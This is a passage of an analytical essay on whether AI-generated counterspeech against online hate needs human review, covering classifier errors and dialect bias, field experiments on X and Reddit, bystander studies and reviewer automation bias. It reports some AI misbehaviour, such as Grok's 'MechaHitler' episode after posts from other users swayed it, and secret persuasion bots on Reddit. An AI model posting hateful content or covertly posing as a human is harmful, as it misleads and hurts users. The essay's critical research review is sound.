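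Tonneau and colleagues then tested publicly available classifiers and two small language models. They measured average precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are actually hateful, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the classifier. The score was 87.2% on short test cases that researchers had designed to probe classifiers, 40% on existing academic collections and 9.4% on the random tweets. To catch more than 80% of the hate, even the best classifier would have had to flag at least a tenth of all tweets. With only 0.7% of tweets hateful, about six in every hundred flagged tweets would be hateful.

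Many of the false positives were merely rude. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier rated most hateful in each sample were offensive without attacking a group. Others quoted hate speech to report or question it. If a woman repeated abuse she had received so that others could see it, the bot could reply by criticizing her language. Some replies were also impossible to judge without the rest of the conversation.

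Larger language models can do better, but they do not always. In tests of implicit hate speech, *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that two earlier open models, LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b, flagged many harmless statements. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports precisions of 0.26 and 0.34 for earlier classifiers and an average of 0.85 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The paper describes this last estimate as uncertain and possibly too high, because the method may have been fitted too closely to the validation data.

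Even at a precision of 0.85, 15% of the replies would go to the wrong people, however well they were written. Under the same assumptions as before, review would be worthwhile if a bad reply did at least about 1.4 times as much harm as a good reply did good.

### Whose harmless comments the software flags

False positives affect some groups more than others. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation software, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The same year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all of them. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the examples. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers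 were less likely to call it offensive.

These findings are old, but some widely used software still has the problem. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a popular toxicity model, toxic-bert, on African American English and standard American English. On average, it scored the African American English as 1.8 times more toxic, and its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times higher. A high score leads to an undeserved reply only if it crosses the threshold the operator set, and Ghimire considers that seemingly neutral threshold the greater danger.

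Suppose that, in the imaginary system, a tenth of the harmless comments are in African American English, and that the system flags 4% of these but 2% of the others. Members of a minority the bot is meant to defend would then get undeserved replies at twice the rate of everyone else, and would receive 18% of all such replies.

Bias can also enter the reply. Companies train language models using reward models, which score possible answers so that the language model learns which ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less well for text in African American Language, with accuracy about 4% lower on average. They often scored such text lower than the same content in mainstream white English, and they favoured answers in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language. A counterspeech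 bot with this bias might answer a heated comment so formally that the commenter takes the reply as a correction of how he speaks.

### Newer models

GPT-3 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are old by 2026 standards, and their error rates are weak evidence of how well a current model writes. The newer evidence is about related questions.

The largest experiments measured accuracy. Obermaier and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which more than 79,000 people discussed politics with language models. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, though the most persuasive models did worse. If a reply contains two claims and each has a 19% chance of being wrong, about a third of replies contain at least one error. The Polish reviewers found a false statement or an unsuitable source in only 2.4% of drafts from GPT-4, an older model. The difference probably comes more from the task than from the models.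 GPT-4 wrote up to 200 characters using a few vetted articles, while the models in the experiments held long conversations, and some were trained to persuade, which made them more convincing but less accurate.

In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) had small open models write counterspeech in English, Spanish and Italian. Replies improved when the prompt spelled out the stereotype behind the comment and how broadly it generalised. Human raters and language models scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, relevance to the comment and strength of argument. These scores show which prompts work better, but not how many replies were unfit to post. The "factuality" score reflects how many specific facts a reply gives, so a reply with four invented statistics could score well.

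An unreviewed system should be compared with people, who also write bad counterspeech. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) uses 1,386 human-written replies that experts had already graded. On a three-point scale for whether a reply could be used without editing, half received the lowest grade and only 11% the highest. By that standard, many of the human replies would fail review too. However, they came from research collections, not from live threads, where a writer can see who is talking and decide not to reply.

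Alali and colleagues tested whether language models could do the grading by comparing 12 open models with the experts, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For single replies, the best result was 0.19. When the models chose the better of two replies, one pair agreed with each other at 0.76, but neither scored above 0.21 with the experts. Several such models may therefore agree that a system's error rate is low only because they miss the same errors. The team did not test closed models such as ChatGPT, and the strongest models of 2026 may judge better.

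### Errors that better writing cannot remove

A stronger model should rarely agree with a plainly hateful comment or produce spam, and many models can now read the pictures that confused the Polish system. But the reviewers in that trial would still have rejected the 238 drafts that answered harmless posts, however well written they were.

Better classification would reduce that number, but people also disagree about whether some comments are hateful. Obermaier and colleagues cite studies in which women and men sometimes disagreed about implicitly sexist comments. When developers keep only the examples on which most labellers agree, the classifier gets the least training on the comments that divide people. Language also changes. The German word *Lügenpresse* ("lying press") has become a term of abuse, and a classifier trained on older examples may not recognise such a term. A model given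 current news would adapt faster, but it would still have to distinguish complaints about grain imports from attacks on Ukrainians.

False facts are still a problem when the correct fact is local or recent. However well a model writes, it can't infer when two doctors left a medical practice. If the notice on the practice's website is out of date, a model that checks the website will repeat the error and link to the notice as support. The right tone also depends on things outside the text, such as whether the target wants a reply at all. Even a reply to the right person, with the right facts, can still do harm if readers resent the bot that wrote it.

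An average error rate also doesn't show the days when nearly everything goes wrong. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly on X without human review. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A few days earlier, Musk had advertised an update that would improve its answers. *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the episode lasted 16 hours.

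In a statement reproduced on the website *groks instructies*, xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds the bot, saying it had brought back outdated code that made Grok susceptible to other users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI also said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, a better model would not have prevented the episode.

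Grok was not built for counterspeech, but a counterspeech system is even more exposed to this kind of fault because all its work involves reading hateful posts. At 10,000 replies a day, it would publish about 6,700 in 16 hours.

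## What generated replies do to posters, targets and bystanders

The harm a bad reply does (*h* in the earlier calculation) and the good a better one does (*b*) depend on the people who read it. Researchers have measured the effect of replies on posters several times, on bystanders occasionally and on targets hardly at all. In nearly all of these experiments, people had written or checked the replies beforehand, so the results are better evidence about *b* than about *h*.

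### A field experiment on X

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested replies on people who had just posted something hateful on X. On weekdays between 7 June and 26 July 2024, they searched for a list of words, many of them ethnic or religious slurs, and read the matching posts to pick out the hateful ones. They kept only active users who had written an original post, and excluded likely bots. They randomly assigned each user to one of five groups. One group received no reply. The other four received replies that were either fixed or generated, and that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. After a few exclusions, 2,664 users remained, or about 530 per group if the groups were equal.

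People wrote five versions of the fixed message for each strategy. One version was "Imagine those words aimed at you or someone you love." For the generated replies, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote two or three short sentences about the post. Each user received one reply. Over the next two weeks, the researchers recorded whether each user deleted the post, counted their hateful posts with a classifier, and used Google's Perspective software to compare the toxicity of their posts before and after the reply.

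| Condition | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generated empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Fixed warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Generated warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Bär and colleagues estimated the effects with a regression that adjusts for differences between users, such as account age, follower count and earlier toxicity. They compared each kind of reply with no reply, and the generated version of each strategy with the fixed one. With three outcomes, that makes 18 comparisons, four of which had a *p*-value below 0.05. The next table shows 95% intervals, calculated from the published estimates and *p*-values, as a rough range of plausible effects.

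| Reply | Compared with | Outcome | Difference | 95% interval | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated empathy | No reply | Users who deleted the post | −2.89 points | −5.6 to −0.2 | 0.035 |
| Fixed warning | No reply | Hateful posts per user | −1.03 | −1.9 to −0.1 | 0.022 |
| Generated warning | Fixed warning | Hateful posts per user | +0.84 | 0.1 to 1.6 | 0.032 |
| Generated empathy | Fixed empathy | Change in toxicity | +2.80 points | 0.0 to 5.6 | 0.048 |

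A reply backfires if the outcome is worse than if nobody had replied. By that standard, only the fall in deletions is a backfire. In groups of 530, about 38 people deleted their posts when nobody replied, and about 20 did after a generated appeal to empathy. The group that received the appeal wrote slightly fewer hateful posts than the group without a reply, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Neither generated reply had a significant effect on toxicity compared with no reply.

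The fall in deletions probably has little to do with the replies being machine-generated. The fixed appeals to empathy, which people wrote, reduced deletions by almost as much (2.62 points, *p* = 0.055). Perhaps a gentle reply makes a poster feel that his post is open to discussion, so he leaves it up to defend it, but Bär and colleagues did not test this.

Comparing generated messages with fixed ones shows which work better, not whether the generated ones do harm. The generated warning did worse than the fixed warning because the fixed warning seems to have worked. Users who received a generated warning wrote 9.16 hateful posts on average, compared with 9.07 for users who received nothing. An operator choosing between the two warnings should prefer the fixed one, but this is no evidence that the generated warning made anybody more hateful. For toxicity, the gap between generated and fixed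 empathy messages is 6.75 points before adjusting for differences between users and 2.80 after.

These comparisons also can't show whether tailoring the replies or having a model write them made the difference. The generated replies were tailored to the post, while the fixed messages were general and written by people. The experiment had no group that received tailored replies written by people.

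#### How firm the results are

If none of the replies had an effect, 18 independent comparisons would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 60% of the time. Four such results are more than chance would usually produce, but the comparisons are not independent. The same fixed-warning group appears in two of the four, so if it happened to contain calmer users, both would look significant. Bär and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests. The strictest common correction would require a *p*-value below about 0.003, and their lowest is 0.022.

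A further analysis weakens the result for warnings. The researchers tested whether replies affected X Premium subscribers, whose posts the platform promotes, differently from other users. Once they allowed for this, the difference between generated and fixed warnings was no longer significant (*p* = 0.107), though that figure covers only non-subscribers, which leaves fewer people to compare. Subscribers who received generated empathy wrote more hateful posts (*p* = 0.012) and more toxic ones (*p* = 0.024) relative to non-subscribers. This could matter a great deal because Premium posts reach more people, but it comes from additional tests on part of the sample.

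The classifier that counted the hateful posts also adds noise, since Tonneau and colleagues showed that such programs do badly on ordinary tweets. Its mistakes should be about equally common in all five groups, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create a false one. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, where Bär and colleagues work, lists their experiment as a preprint from November 2024, and no later version seems to have settled these doubts.

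#### What the experiment cannot show about review

Bär and colleagues read every post before choosing whom to answer, and they checked each reply for tone, bias and cultural sensitivity. The generated replies still did poorly, so the experiment cannot show that a lack of review caused the harm. To test that, researchers would have to post some drafts without review and others only after approval. If anything, the results weaken the case for approval, because a reviewer who removes every offensive draft may be left with replies that do no good.

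Some of the published examples are also debatable. One user wrote "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI", which is abusive but attacks a politician rather than a social group. The reply explained that such labels disrespect the victims of the real Nazi regime. Another user called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite, and the reply warned of "potential legal repercussions". Ackman is Jewish and the word has an antisemitic history, so the post may well be hateful, but the legal warning is much harder to defend.

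The accounts were also unusual. Each had a unisex English name and gave no sign that a model wrote some of its replies. The researchers made them look natural by posting remarks about sunsets and sharing posts from organisations such as NASA, and told the users about the study only afterwards. An operator who labels its bot, as Podolak and colleagues did in Poland, may get better or worse results.

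### Why an earlier experiment found the opposite

Bär and colleagues modelled their fixed messages on an experiment that Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues reported in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (2021). The experiment compared empathy, humour and warnings with no reply among 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Appeals to empathy increased deletions by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

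If about 7% of users would have deleted their posts anyway, as on X in 2024, an increase of 0.2 standard deviations is roughly five percentage points. Empathy raised deletions in one experiment and lowered them in the other. Warnings raised deletions only in the experiment where empathy lowered them.

Bär and colleagues suspect that the platform changed. X had become more hostile by 2024, and posters may have had less reason to fear consequences for what they wrote. That could explain why empathy stopped working, but it doesn't easily explain why the fixed warning succeeded, since a warning should also be less effective when posters don't expect consequences. Chance may account for part of the disagreement. An operator could not safely choose a strategy from either experiment alone, and would do better to test several on its own platform, leaving some comments unanswered for comparison.

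### A bot with prepared sentences

*Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial that comes closest to automatic posting. For about six months, a bot monitored two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, and replied within three to six minutes whenever its software detected a personal attack. In earlier testing, more than 93% of the comments the software flagged were attacks.

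The bot assembled its replies from prepared pieces, without a language model: a greeting, a few words of understanding, and a message that expressed disapproval, recalled a general norm or asked for empathy. One suggested that "using kinder words might be a way to go". Samurai Labs, which built the system, says in a presentation that the pieces could form more than 100,000 different replies. Probably nobody read them all, but the bot couldn't make up a statistic about refugees, for example, because it could only rearrange prepared sentences.

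The researchers compared 454 users who received a reply with 437 users of other forums who did not. They calculated what share of each person's comments were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after.

| Message | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General norm | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| No reply | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All three messages did significantly better than no reply, with no significant differences between them. A user who wrote 100 comments in two months would have made about one fewer attack every three or four months. That would be a remarkably large effect for a single automatic reply.

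This result calls for caution, though, because the researchers did not assign users to the two groups at random, and people who argue about men's rights may differ from people on other forums. The groups also differed in timing. The bot replied just after an attack, whereas the researchers picked a random moment for each user in the comparison group. People often attack others in bursts, during a bad week or one long quarrel, and then calm down without any help, so a reply at the height of a burst will seem to work even if it has no effect.

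Bilewicz and colleagues also excluded anyone who commented less often after the rebuke than before, including anyone who left Reddit in anger. Four of the seven authors worked for Samurai Labs. The company also reported in a presentation that aggressive comments on r/MensRights fell from 0.90% of all comments in early 2019 to 0.73% that summer, but a change of that size in a single forum could have many causes.

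Like Bär and colleagues, the team disguised its bot as a human user. They bought an account with an existing history and gave it a male username. One of them also used it every day to chat about octopuses and recommend jazz albums. The results may therefore depend on users believing that a man had asked them to be kinder.

No published field trial seems to have measured the effect of posting counterspeech that a language model wrote and nobody had read. Bilewicz and colleagues didn't use a language model, and Bär and colleagues checked the text. Hutchins let a model answer his trolls unsupervised but had no comparison group.

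### How posters answer back

Posters react to counterspeech in very different ways, which an average effect doesn't show. For *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) collected 5,723 exchanges from 42 Reddit forums in which one user wrote something hateful and another challenged it. The poster did not return to the conversation in 33% of the exchanges, returned without further hate in 47%, and returned with more hate in 20%, so about three in ten of the posters who returned were hateful again.

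Hateful returns were most common in meme forums (27%) and least common in discussion forums (15%). Posters tended to return after replies that addressed them as "you" or expressed negative feelings, and to stay away after more positive ones. Among those who returned, respectful replies were associated with calmer answers and aggressive replies with more hate.

People wrote these replies, and we can't tell from the figures what effect the replies had. Someone who receives an aggressive reply has often written something especially vicious and might have carried on anyway. The study also didn't compare these exchanges with hateful comments that nobody challenged. The researchers left out exchanges that ended with the counterspeech, so silence is more common than the reported 33%. A poster counted as returning without hate may only have written "I stand by what I said".

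Even so, a rate of one hateful response in five is a useful warning for anyone who plans to automate replies. A system that posts 10,000 replies a day and gets similar reactions would provoke up to 2,000 new hateful comments a day, all in threads the target may be reading. These would be reactions to good replies, so reviewers could not prevent them by rejecting bad drafts.

Polite replies may prevent some quarrels without changing anyone's behavior. USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024) reports research in which polite counterspeech had little or no effect on whether users stayed active in hateful forums, while hostile replies made them about 10% more likely to leave. The researchers still advise against hostility because it makes discussion nastier for everyone and may drive people to unmoderated forums where nobody challenges them. Language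 models tend to write politely, and most reviewers would reject anything else.

### Why a persuasive reply may change nobody

In July 2026, Cima and colleagues published results that at first seem to contradict the experiment on X. They tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments in Reddit's political forums, all with Llama 2 13B, an older and smaller model. Some versions received up to two earlier messages from the thread. Others received ten of the poster's previous comments or a summary of the poster's interests and style. Recruited raters found the replies more suitable and more persuasive when the model had both the thread and the poster's history. Several other ways of adding context, such as further training on forum comments, did not improve the replies or made them worse.

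Much of the contradiction comes from how the two teams use the word "generic". Cima and colleagues call a reply generic if the model saw only the toxic message. Bär and colleagues call the same kind of reply contextualized, because their generic messages were fixed texts that ignored the post. Cima's team found that generated replies can improve when the model has more context, and Bär's team found that replies generated with little context did worse than fixed ones, so both findings can be true. Nobody seems to have tested replies generated with more context on live posters.

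Ratings and behaviour may also diverge because the raters were not the people being corrected. A rater can judge a polite correction of a stranger on its merits, but the stranger reads it as a public rebuke, in front of his friends, from an account that has gone through his old comments. The details that make the reply seem well informed to the rater may seem intrusive to him.

Ratings also compare replies only with each other, not with posting no reply, so the reply rated most persuasive of 36 versions may still have no effect. People can also agree with an argument without changing their habits. Bär and colleagues point out that people who promise in surveys to behave civilly do not always do so. Researchers who worked with seven large Reddit communities found the same gap when they invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot. Many took part in good faith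 and some expressed remorse, but in the following month their behaviour did not differ significantly from that of a comparison group.

High ratings are still worth something if the reply is meant for bystanders, who resemble the raters more than the poster does.

### Bystanders and the temptation to leave it to the bot

Wang and colleagues studied bystanders directly, using Civilbot, a bot they built to reply to hateful posts on an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Its name marked it as an official agent of the platform. GPT-5 wrote the replies, and two of the researchers had it rewrite any that did not follow the intended strategy. The 52 participants were mostly university students with an average age of 20. All were active online and opposed to hate speech but usually kept quiet. Each read eight hateful posts and answered questions before and after seeing Civilbot's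 reply.

Participants found the bot fairly credible (3.33 out of 5) but rated the strength of its arguments lower, at 2.84. Many thought it sounded formulaic or missed the point. Replies that appealed to reason did better than those that appealed to feeling, especially when the tone was friendly. Some participants objected to replies to mild posts, and one said that such a reply "really felt like attacking someone". As with the false positives in Poland, writing the reply well did not help when the original comment hardly warranted one.

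The strategies differed only in their ratings. Whether the bot asked a question, used a friendly tone or appealed to reason made no significant difference to participants' confidence in opposing hate or their willingness to join in. Both rose only slightly overall. No participant saw a thread without a reply or with a reply from a person, so part of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice.

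#### Four reactions to the same bot

In interviews, participants described four ways that Civilbot affected their readiness to speak. Some took a good reply as guidance. One said the bot reminded her not to generalise about Koreans, and she then thought of examples for her own reply. Others took a good reply as a reason not to reply themselves. One said, "I don't want to be the pioneer or opinion leader," and preferred to like the bot's comment.

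Participants' reactions to bad replies also varied. One lost confidence because the AI had more information about the subject than she did and still did poorly. Another felt he had to step in because the bot's reply had missed the point and he "couldn't resist correcting it". The researchers think hesitant people tend to lose confidence and confident people tend to step in, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

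The participant who prefers to click "like" illustrates a common worry that people may stop feeling they have to object if a bot always does. The loss may be small among people who rarely spoke up before, and a like is still more than silence. The greater danger is that some people who do write replies, such as the members of #iamhere, will leave the task to the bot, and the thread will lose the replies that show human support. Wang and colleagues recruited people who usually stay silent, so their results can't show whether this happens.

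The participants did not want the bot to answer everything. They thought it most useful under prominent posts that set the tone of a discussion, and they preferred removing extreme abuse to replying to it. They also wanted the bot to be less harsh than they were. Their own replies tended to be negative in tone, but several thought it wrong for a machine to attack a human.

Human counterspeech does not always influence bystanders either. In an experiment with 250 adults in Britain, *Tackling hate speech online* compared replies that educated the poster, called on others to intervene, changed the subject or abused the poster. Overall, the replies did not affect what participants said they would do next, although changing the subject made them more inclined to ignore the hate speech. If human replies have so little effect on intentions, a small effect from a labelled bot is not surprising.

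There is even less evidence from live platforms. In Poland, Podolak and colleagues found more replies under posts that their bot had answered, but did not establish whether bystanders wrote them.

### When readers know or suspect a machine

Bär and colleagues think that some posters on X may have recognised the generated replies as machine-written and felt deceived. They didn't ask the posters, so this is a guess. There is some evidence that posters could have recognised the replies as machine-written.

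Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, asked two research assistants to distinguish replies written by people from replies generated by Llama 2. For three of the four ways of generating replies, the assistants were almost always right, scoring 0.94 to 0.96 out of 1. For the fourth, in which the researchers trained the model further on existing counterspeech, the assistants scored only 0.55, while a classifier scored 0.86. Generated replies were more polite than those of Reddit users and usually less specific. They often used phrases such as "It's understandable that", and sometimes objected to a single word without addressing the actual insult.

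The assistants knew that half of their task was to spot generated replies. Someone scrolling through his notifications isn't looking for them, and current models write less stiffly than Llama 2. But people in 2026 have read a great deal of generated text and may suspect it everywhere, including in replies that a person wrote. The assistants also sometimes mistook paid writers' replies for generated ones, because the writers had used stock phrases such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable."

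If sounding like a machine ruins a reply, as Bär and colleagues suggest, their fixed warning should have failed too. It was just as formulaic as the generated replies, yet it was the only reply in their experiment that significantly reduced hateful posts. A warning may be an exception because people don't mind if it lacks warmth.

Experiments with labels suggest that an argument loses little of its persuasive force when readers are told a machine wrote it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes a survey experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which these labels did not stop political messages from persuading people. Some of Civilbot's readers thought it more objective than an ordinary user because it was a bot, and one remarked that people usually won't argue with a robot.

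Participants reacted worse to expressions of feeling. When Civilbot wrote that it stood with a group, one participant called it "just a void machine" and said he would believe the same words from a real person. Others disliked its use of "I". These reactions are consistent with the argument about hollow solidarity and the division of labour that Obermaier and colleagues propose.

Hiding that a bot wrote the replies avoids the problem only until someone finds out. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to study persuasion on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million users. When the moderators revealed this, Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the experiment. A counterspeech operator would have more to lose than these researchers, whose bots were not there to counter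 hate. Once people know that some of the supportive accounts in a forum were fake, they have reason to doubt the real ones.

### Targets

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a generated reply comforts or hurts the people whom a hateful comment attacks. This gap is striking because supporting targets is one of the main reasons to reply. Rieger and Haim note that the groups who receive the most hate are often among those most likely to engage in counterspeech or benefit from it. Yet *The Role of AI for Counter Speech* (2026), a special journal issue from Cogitatio Press, had published nine articles by late November 2026, and none has a title that suggests a study of targets.

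The closest evidence is *Empowering Creators in the Fight Against Online Hate* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which used interviews to explore AI counterspeech tools with creators who face hate on social media. It concludes that such tools should be sensitive to context and leave control with the creator. Because this finding concerns tools that targets operate themselves, it doesn't show how they feel when a bot replies on their behalf uninvited.

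Some of Wang and colleagues' participants were probably targets too, since more than half were women and the posts they could choose from included misogynistic ones. But the researchers questioned them as bystanders and did not separately analyse how people reacted to attacks on their own group. A few participants said that when a comment section was full of racism, the bot reassured them that ordinary human values still existed. Others feared that a harsh reply would escalate the quarrel and hurt victims who were already reluctant to speak in public.

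Bär and colleagues cite research in which people often reacted negatively once they recognised that a machine had written a message meant to show empathy. They use this finding to explain the behaviour of posters, but it applies at least as well to someone who has just been insulted and wants to know whether anyone cares.

A generated reply can hurt its target even if she believes a person wrote it. One poster on X complained that Muslims hate Christians and never support them. Llama 3's reply began, "I understand that you may feel frustrated by perceived lack of support", before objecting to the generalisation. A Muslim reader might find this sensible, or might wonder why the reply sympathised with the poster. In an example from Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, a man wrote that he would not help a feminist who was on fire, and called her an obscene name. The generated reply did not mention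 the name and recommended "empathy, understanding, and constructive dialogue". For the woman, that comes close to an invitation to talk things over with him.

Neither reply contains a false fact or a slur, and both would pass most filters. With so little evidence, a reviewer who wanted to protect the target could only guess how the target would read them. A fairly simple experiment would help. Researchers could show members of an attacked group the same thread with no reply, with a reply from a labelled bot, and with the same reply under a person's name, then ask how safe and supported they feel. The difference between the responses to the bot and to the named person would measure how much human authorship matters to the people the reply is supposed to protect.

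## Whether human reviewers catch bad replies

A reviewer can only guess how a target will feel about a reply, but many other faults are visible in the comment or the draft. The case for approval before posting depends on reviewers finding most of them. For counterspeech, nobody seems to have measured the share of bad drafts that a reviewer stops (*c* in the earlier calculation). Podolak and colleagues' four reviewers rejected nearly a third of the drafts, but that doesn't show how many bad drafts they approved. To find out, somebody would have to recheck the approved replies or slip in drafts with known errors.

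Reviewing also combines three jobs: judging whether the comment deserves a reply, checking the draft for errors, and improving it. A person can be good at one and poor at another. For example, an experienced counterspeaker may make a stiff draft moving but miss that its statistic is invented, and a careful fact-checker may approve an accurate correction without noticing that the comment didn't need one.

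### What experts do with drafts

Professionals change generated drafts more often than not. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, wrote 108 hateful comments, each combining a false or misleading claim with a stereotype. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered each comment three times. One reply followed fact-checkers' guidelines and drew on a fact-checking article, another followed guidelines from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and drew on their reports, and the third combined both approaches. Eleven fact-checkers and twelve NGO workers then revised the 324 drafts. Each draft went to one expert, who checked its facts against the supplied documents and adjusted its tone and wording.

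The experts left 40% of the drafts unchanged. The edit score in the table measures how much they changed the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.4, editing a draft takes about as much effort as rewriting it.

| Style of draft | Who revised it | Drafts | Share changed | Edit score of changed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| NGO | NGO workers | 108 | 73.1% | 0.36 |
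| Combined | Fact-checkers | 32 | 43.8% | 0.29 |
| Combined | NGO workers | 76 | 68.4% | 0.35 |

In one example, a commenter complained about uncontrolled immigration and added that "even Obama said it". The draft reply included an acknowledgement that Obama had voiced concerns and ended with a general remark about balanced policies and the contributions of immigrants. A fact-checker added that Obama had said it in 2005, as a senator, and cut the closing remark because it did not fit the fact-checkers' guidelines. In other drafts, the fact-checkers split long sentences, added details from fact-checking articles and removed stock phrases such as "it's important to recognize".

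Six volunteers compared the most heavily edited replies with their original drafts. They preferred the edited version 68% of the time for following the guidelines, 64% for precise and complete information, and 63% for naturalness. So in about a third of comparisons they preferred a draft that an expert thought needed substantial work.

These results are much better evidence of how well experts improve a draft than of how well they check it. Martone and colleagues don't report how many drafts contained errors, or how many errors the experts missed. No expert had to judge whether a comment deserved a reply, because the researchers had written every comment to be hateful. In Poland, replies to comments that didn't deserve one were the largest category of rejected drafts. The experts also received documents about the claim in question, whereas a reviewer on the regional newspaper's page would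 have to ring the medical practice to find out when the doctors left.

The work took 44 hours, or about eight minutes per draft, including the time the experts spent marking the passages that supported each reply. At that pace, one person would need nearly seven hours to review the fifty or so drafts produced each day in the Polish trial. A platform with 10,000 drafts a day would need more than 1,300 hours of daily review.

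### Suggestions that save time and suggestions that cost it

NGO volunteers also needed roughly eight minutes to write a reply from scratch. Yi-Ling Chung, who later led the review of 90 papers, and her colleagues tested a suggestion tool with 112 volunteers from three organisations in Britain, France and Italy that respond to hatred of Muslims. *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages* (2021) reports that 62 volunteers used a version that offered four possible replies to each comment, while 50 used a version without suggestions. The tool retrieved replies that NGO workers had already written to similar comments and did not use a model to generate new ones.

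With suggestions, volunteers took about two to five minutes per reply, depending on the country and on whether they adapted a suggestion or wrote something new. They adapted a suggestion 999 times and wrote a new reply 335 times. They edited the adapted suggestions heavily, with an average edit score above 0.4, so the suggestions saved little typing. The suggestions saved time mainly by giving volunteers ideas and arguments that they would otherwise have had to look for.

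The case for approval depends on a person needing much less time to read a draft than to write a reply. That seems true when the suggestion comes from a trusted colleague and the reader only borrows from it. Much of the saving may disappear when the reader has to check a generated draft against its sources. The two experiments used different people, comments and instructions, so the match at eight minutes may be a coincidence.

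Chung's team observed that volunteers who had seen suggested replies were likely to think and write along the same lines. A reviewer who starts from a draft full of statistics may correct the statistics without asking whether a joke, or no reply at all, would have been better.

Co-writing tools try to prevent this by asking for the user's own thoughts before offering any text. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing*, Ding, Ping and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called CounterQuill with 20 people. It taught them about hate speech and had them mark the hateful parts of a comment and consider its effect on the target before helping them write. Participants took an average of 41 minutes to write one reply. In interviews, 14 said they felt some ownership of their reply because they could keep their own sentences and choose which ones the model reworked.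 The researchers did not assess the quality of the replies.

CounterQuill's lessons may be more useful to reviewers than its writing help. Before the training, 19 of the 20 participants struggled to recognise implicit hate, although more than half had already written counterspeech. An operator who hires people to judge borderline comments can't assume they already know how.

Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, tested a counterspeech browser extension with ten people. Each person replied to three hateful comments unaided, then replied to the same comments using the extension, which required an idea from the user and offered three editable suggestions. Average time rose from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on all five qualities they considered, with the largest gain in empathy, from 3.11 to 3.98 out of 5.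 But the writers had already practised on the same comments, and the raters hardly agreed with one another. Willingness to post publicly rose for four people, fell for two and stayed the same for four.

One participant felt fully responsible for the reply because it was based on their own idea. But people can feel responsible for a text they have not checked, and neither team planted a false fact to see whether users would notice it.

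### Why people approve bad drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip independent checks when they already have a lot to think about. A long queue of drafts, each with a deadline, creates those conditions. If most drafts are good, reviewers rarely find a problem, so checking also starts to seem pointless.

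Some doctors already check model-drafted answers to patients' messages before sending them. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care doctors. Each doctor received 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to the medical information service epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. If 13 to 15 doctors missed each error, *c* was 25% to 35%.

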